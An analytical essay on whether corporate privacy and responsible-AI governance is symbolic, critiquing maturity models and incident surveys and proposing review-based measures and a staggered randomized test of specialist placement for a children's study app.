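Researchers have reached very different conclusions about whether corporate privacy work is symbolic. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers had named as leaders. These officers did much more than the law required, and talked more about keeping customers' trust than about legal notices. The most successful reported to the board and had influence with the chief executive. They also shared responsibility with senior managers in the business units, and some companies placed trained privacy staff in those units.

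Waldman interviewed nearly 80 technologists and 14 lawyers at private firms for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), and heard a different account from the people who design products. Many of the technologists' companies had no checklists or assessments for building privacy into a design, or never used the ones they had. Privacy staff rarely met engineers, even during weeks of intense design work. Eleven interviewees remembered discussing privacy only when they joined the company, and one web designer recalled a five-minute talk. Several equated privacy with encryption, so they would have considered the job done once the data was secure.

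Waldman's later work is more critical. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he applied Edelman's ideas to privacy and argued that people were mistaking training, audits and paper trails for real compliance with the law. In Axios's *The privacy smokescreen* (2019), he said such things had "all the trappings of systems" but were window dressing. He told TeachPrivacy that privacy impact assessments should identify risks to consumers, but the professionals he interviewed talked about risks to the company. Some vendors sold forms that were already more than half filled in. Waldman's *Industry Unbound* draws on nearly four years of interviews, surveys and field observation. According to Jotwell's review, the book describes companies that limited the influence of well-meaning privacy staff and made their work serve data collection.

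The choice of interviewees explains some of the difference. Leading privacy officers probably worked at unusually good companies and had reason to believe in their own influence. Waldman found about a third of his interviewees through other interviewees and does not claim that they represent all technologists. Some worked at start-ups that may have had no privacy officer. But Bamberger and Mulligan told Solove, a law professor, that they had also interviewed engineers and others at the same firms for their later book.

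The two projects also looked for different things. A privacy officer can have real influence over the board even if an engineer has never heard of her policy. He may also not know that she had a feature removed before the plan reached him. Neither project counted how often a privacy officer's advice changed a product.

Changes in the law may explain some of the rest. For that later book, *Privacy on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan compared five countries. They drew on almost 100 interviews, according to their article *The Modern Privacy Function*. Companies in Germany and the United States, where regulation was more ambiguous, had the strongest privacy practices. Those in France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, tended towards compliance processes. Europe's detailed privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, so the paperwork Waldman later described is roughly what one would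 expect from Bamberger and Mulligan's findings.

This seems to contradict Edelman, who thought ambiguous law encouraged symbolic compliance. Both can be true if ambiguity lets companies do either more or less than the law intends, and outside pressure determines which. The officers in Bamberger and Mulligan's study credited an active regulator, laws on disclosing data breaches, and attention from campaigners and the press. Waldman also found that companies that had faced strong regulatory action were better at building privacy into their designs.

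The study app's board could run a small version of the missing study in an afternoon. It could ask the head of responsible AI to name five products her team changed this year, then ask a randomly chosen engineer on each product what changed and why.

### What a maturity score measures

Many companies assess themselves with a maturity model, a scale that runs from having hardly begun to having everything in place. *Responsible AI Maturity Model* (Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues, 2023), developed at Microsoft, has 24 dimensions drawn from interviews and focus groups with more than 90 specialists and practitioners. Its five levels are latent, emerging, developing, realising and leading. A later version, *Towards a Responsible AI Organizational Maturity Model* (2025), sorts the dimensions into organisational foundations, the team's approach and responsible AI practices, and stresses that they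 depend on one another.

This makes the model a good list of things to discuss. The study app's company might discover that it has a sound policy but doesn't routinely bring specialists in early. But the dimensions reflect what experts think is important, and experts can be wrong about what protects users. Interviews with them can't establish that a "leading" company harms fewer people than a "developing" one. The 2025 paper fairly calls the framework "an initial step".

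In *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024) gave each of 1,000 companies two scores out of 100. The researchers, from Stanford and the consultancy Accenture, surveyed senior executives in 20 countries in February and March 2024. They excluded companies with annual revenue below $499 million.

For the organisational score, executives chose descriptions of how far their company had developed its governance, risk management and similar processes. Each answer was worth 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, and the score was the average. For the operational score, executives first selected the risks relevant to their company. They then answered questions about specific measures against those risks, such as reducing bias or testing for attacks. Each measure was worth 100 points if it was fully in operation and 0 if not.

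Nine per cent of companies reached the top organisational level, but only 0.8% reached the top operational level, and none reached both. The average operational score was about 35, and 7% scored zero. Reuel and colleagues conclude that companies may appear better prepared than they are. That is plausible and fits the interview studies, but the scoring exaggerates the gap between organisational and operational results, because a company halfway through introducing a process can earn 50 organisational points for it, while one halfway through introducing a bias test earns no operational points.

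A company can also get a higher operational score by overlooking risks. Suppose there are four possible measures for each risk. A company that names one risk and has all four measures scores 100. Another names five risks and has 12 of the 20 measures, so it scores 60, although it has three times as many measures in place. Reuel and colleagues found that companies naming more risks tended to have lower operational scores. They think this may reflect the difficulty of managing many risks, but the scoring method could also have contributed.

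Executives may also overstate what their companies have in place. In the same survey, 45.5% said their company had an AI ethics board or equivalent. Portfolio Adviser's *Boards talking AI but not governing it* describes data on almost 3,000 companies, of which 40% reported board or committee oversight of AI, but only 31% could provide evidence of a dedicated team or resource. ISS Governance's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) examined the public disclosures of 3,048 American companies and found that 245 (8%) disclosed board oversight of AI. These figures cover different companies and structures, and a board can oversee AI without disclosing it. They still suggest that surveys should ask respondents who answer yes for a document or a name as evidence.

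### Whether any score goes with less harm

Reuel and colleagues did not compare their scores with a record of harm. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) does cover both maturity and incidents. The survey it reports, which is also the source of Stanford HAI's figures, covered about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026. Organisations that gave clear ownership of responsible AI to governance specialists, or to audit and ethics teams, averaged 2.6 on the four-point maturity scale, compared with 1.8 for those with no clear owner. However, governance is one of the score's five dimensions, so having an owner probably raises the score directly.

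Average maturity rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year, but the share of organisations reporting an incident stayed at 8%. Greater maturity could still be reducing incidents, because companies may also have become better at noticing them. In addition, 8% of 500 is about 40 organisations, too few to compare mature and immature ones reliably. A quarter of respondents credited their policies with reducing incidents, which is hard to reconcile with so few reporting any. Some may have meant incidents they had expected but never had.

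Other surveys report very different rates. EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives, and 99% reported financial losses from AI-related risks. A survey by the technology services company Infosys found that 95% of enterprises had experienced incidents, according to Entrepreneur India's *Agentic AI Gains Traction but 86% of Enterprises Expect Heightened Risks* (2025). The difference between 8% and 99% must be due more to the questions than to the companies. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that inconsistent definitions make it difficult to compare incidents and learn from them. EY also found that companies with real-time monitoring were 34% more likely to report improved revenue growth, but revenue growth doesn't show whether a company harmed fewer people.

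Only Infosys appears to have linked a score to less harm. Its report *Responsible Enterprise AI in the Agentic Era* links meeting all its standards to 39% lower financial losses from AI incidents and 18% lower severity. Infosys' *Responsible AI Radar infographic* (2025) specifies that the 39% refers to costs per AI initiative, compared with companies that meet only a few standards. A company that met all the standards but ran twice as many initiatives as one that met only a few would therefore have 22% higher total incident costs. Only 2% of companies met all the standards, or about 30 if each of the roughly 1,500 executives represented a different company. The 39% figure also omits harm to users that costs the company nothing. Infosys sells AI services, so it has an interest in the result.

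In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) used software to search reports of 480 cases from the AI Incident Database for signs that organisations had followed European law and an American voluntary framework. Organisations' own monitoring had detected only 24 of the incidents (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the others. Of the 24 detected internally, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with the EU's duty to monitor AI after release, compared with 5.3% of the rest.

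That gap is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers treated how an incident came to light as one sign of monitoring. An incident that a company detected itself was therefore likely to count as compliant. Mumtaz and colleagues also point out that companies with monitoring may be better run in general, and the database probably misses problems that companies find and fix quietly. Their study is a reason to invest in monitoring, but it doesn't measure whether monitoring reduces harm. The bank studies had a big advantage here, because they could use share prices to measure losses every trading day.

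### Four better measures

A company doesn't have to wait for better research to improve on counting courses and documents. It can track what happens to concerns and products:

| Measure | What to count | Which total to compare it with | How people could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reviews that changed a product | Reviews after which the team altered its registered plan to reduce a named harm | All reviews completed in the period | Adding a bad feature so that the reviewers can remove it |
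| Time from concern to decision | Days from the written concern to a decision by someone with authority | None; report the median and the oldest open case | Discouraging people from writing concerns down |
| Share of overruled concerns with written reasons | Overruled concerns for which the decision-maker signed reasons before release | All overruled concerns, including those nobody answered before release | Using the same paragraph every time |
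| Share of known problems found only after release | Problems that somebody first found after release | All known problems, whether found before or after release | Not looking for problems after release |

If 18 of the study app's 72 reviews changed a product, the first figure is 25%. This figure has no correct value, and one near zero may mean either that reviews come too late to matter or that teams have learned to design better products before the review. The board should therefore look at a few cases each quarter and have a specialist who did not take part in the review judge whether the change was substantial, which would exclude minor edits such as changing "Hi!" to "Hello!"

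Average time to a decision can be misleading if it leaves out unresolved concerns. Suppose managers settled five concerns in 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 days, while a sixth has been open for 90 days. The median for the settled concerns is 5 days, but it excludes the open concern, which is probably the one the board most needs to hear about.

The share of overruled concerns with written reasons will also look too high if it leaves out concerns that managers never answered before release. Suppose managers formally overruled 12 concerns and gave written reasons for 11, or 92%. If they also released products without answering another eight concerns, they overruled 20 in practice and gave reasons for 55%.

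### When better detection looks like failure

The last measure needs the most care. If the company finds 30 problems before release and 10 afterwards, 25% of the 40 known problems reached users before anyone noticed. The company would like this figure to fall, but the figure leaves out problems that nobody has found, so it depends on how hard the company looks.

Suppose there were really 80 problems. The company found 30 before release, so the other 50 reached users, and it later found 10 of those. The next table compares this with other possibilities:

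| | Found before release | Reached users | Found after release | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original testing and monitoring | 30 | 50 | 10 | 25% |
| No monitoring after release | 30 | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Better monitoring | 30 | 50 | 30 | 50% |
| Better monitoring and better testing | 50 | 30 | 18 | 26% |

Better monitoring doubles the reported share from 25% to 50%, even though the products are no worse and the company can now fix 20 more problems. If the company also improves its testing, the number of problems that reach users falls from 50 to 30, but the reported share only returns to about 25%. The company would score best on this measure if it did no monitoring.

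The company should record how much monitoring it did, and compare problem counts between periods only when the amount of monitoring was similar. It can also estimate how many problems remain by having two people test the released products separately. Suppose the first tester finds 20 problems and the second finds 15, six of which the first also found. The second tester found 30% of the first tester's problems. If she found about the same share of all problems, there are about 50 in total. The two testers found 29 different problems between them, so roughly 21 remain unfound. The estimate will be too low if both testers tend to notice the same obvious problems.

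None of the four measures counts harm directly, so the company also needs a fixed test of what users experience. It could take a random sample of 1,000 long conversations each month, remove the names, and have two people label the chatbot's replies to goodbyes using the same definitions every time. Unlike a count of complaints, the share of replies labelled harmful would not rise just because more parents had learned how to complain.

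### Testing a structure in some teams first

With a measure like this, a company could test a new structure. Suppose the study app's company has ten product teams and wants to know whether specialists do more good when they sit with a product team but report to the central team. It pairs teams with similar products and risks, such as the chatbot and the tutor, and tosses a coin to decide which team in each pair gets its specialist in January and which in July. All ten teams keep the existing launch review, so no child loses a protection.

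An outside tester runs a fixed set of tests on all ten products in December and again at the end of June, without knowing which teams have a specialist. If harmful replies fall from 8% to 4% in the chatbot and from 6% to 5% in the tutor, the chatbot has improved by three percentage points more. If the company tested only the chatbot, it would credit the specialist with all four points, including any improvement due to an update from its model supplier. When the other five teams get their specialists in July, the company can check whether their products catch up.

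Ten teams are enough to detect only a very consistent effect. If the new structure made no difference, the early team would have an even chance of improving more in each pair. It would do so in all five pairs about 3% of the time, and in at least four about 19% of the time, so the company should be cautious about anything short of five out of five. A group with 40 units could form 20 pairs, and the early unit would do better in 15 or more of them by luck only about 2% of the time.

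Several things could spoil the test:

- **Volunteers go first.** If managers choose when to start, those who already care about harm will probably start early, and their products might have improved anyway.
- **The early teams get more help.** A specialist in every early team adds working hours as well as a new structure. The late teams should have the same number of hours available as advice on request, so that only the arrangement differs.
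- **The benefits spread.** If the chatbot's specialist improves a safety filter that all ten products use, every product gets better and the difference disappears. Teams that share important software should start together, though this leaves fewer groups to compare.
- **The teams learn the test.** Engineers who know the test conversations can fix those replies and leave similar ones alone, so the outside tester should keep the conversations secret.
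- **The company changes its mind.** Executives may reorganise the teams in April, or stop the test as soon as the results look good. Before it begins, they should give the auditor a written plan that states the main measure and the end date.

The test is also unlikely to detect rare harms. If a product causes a serious injury once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of including one. The company could test for warning signs instead, such as the safety filter missing a pupil's worsening mood, but it would have to assume that fewer warning signs mean fewer injuries. Companies could check that assumption by running the same test and pooling their records of serious harm, provided they agreed on what counts as an incident.
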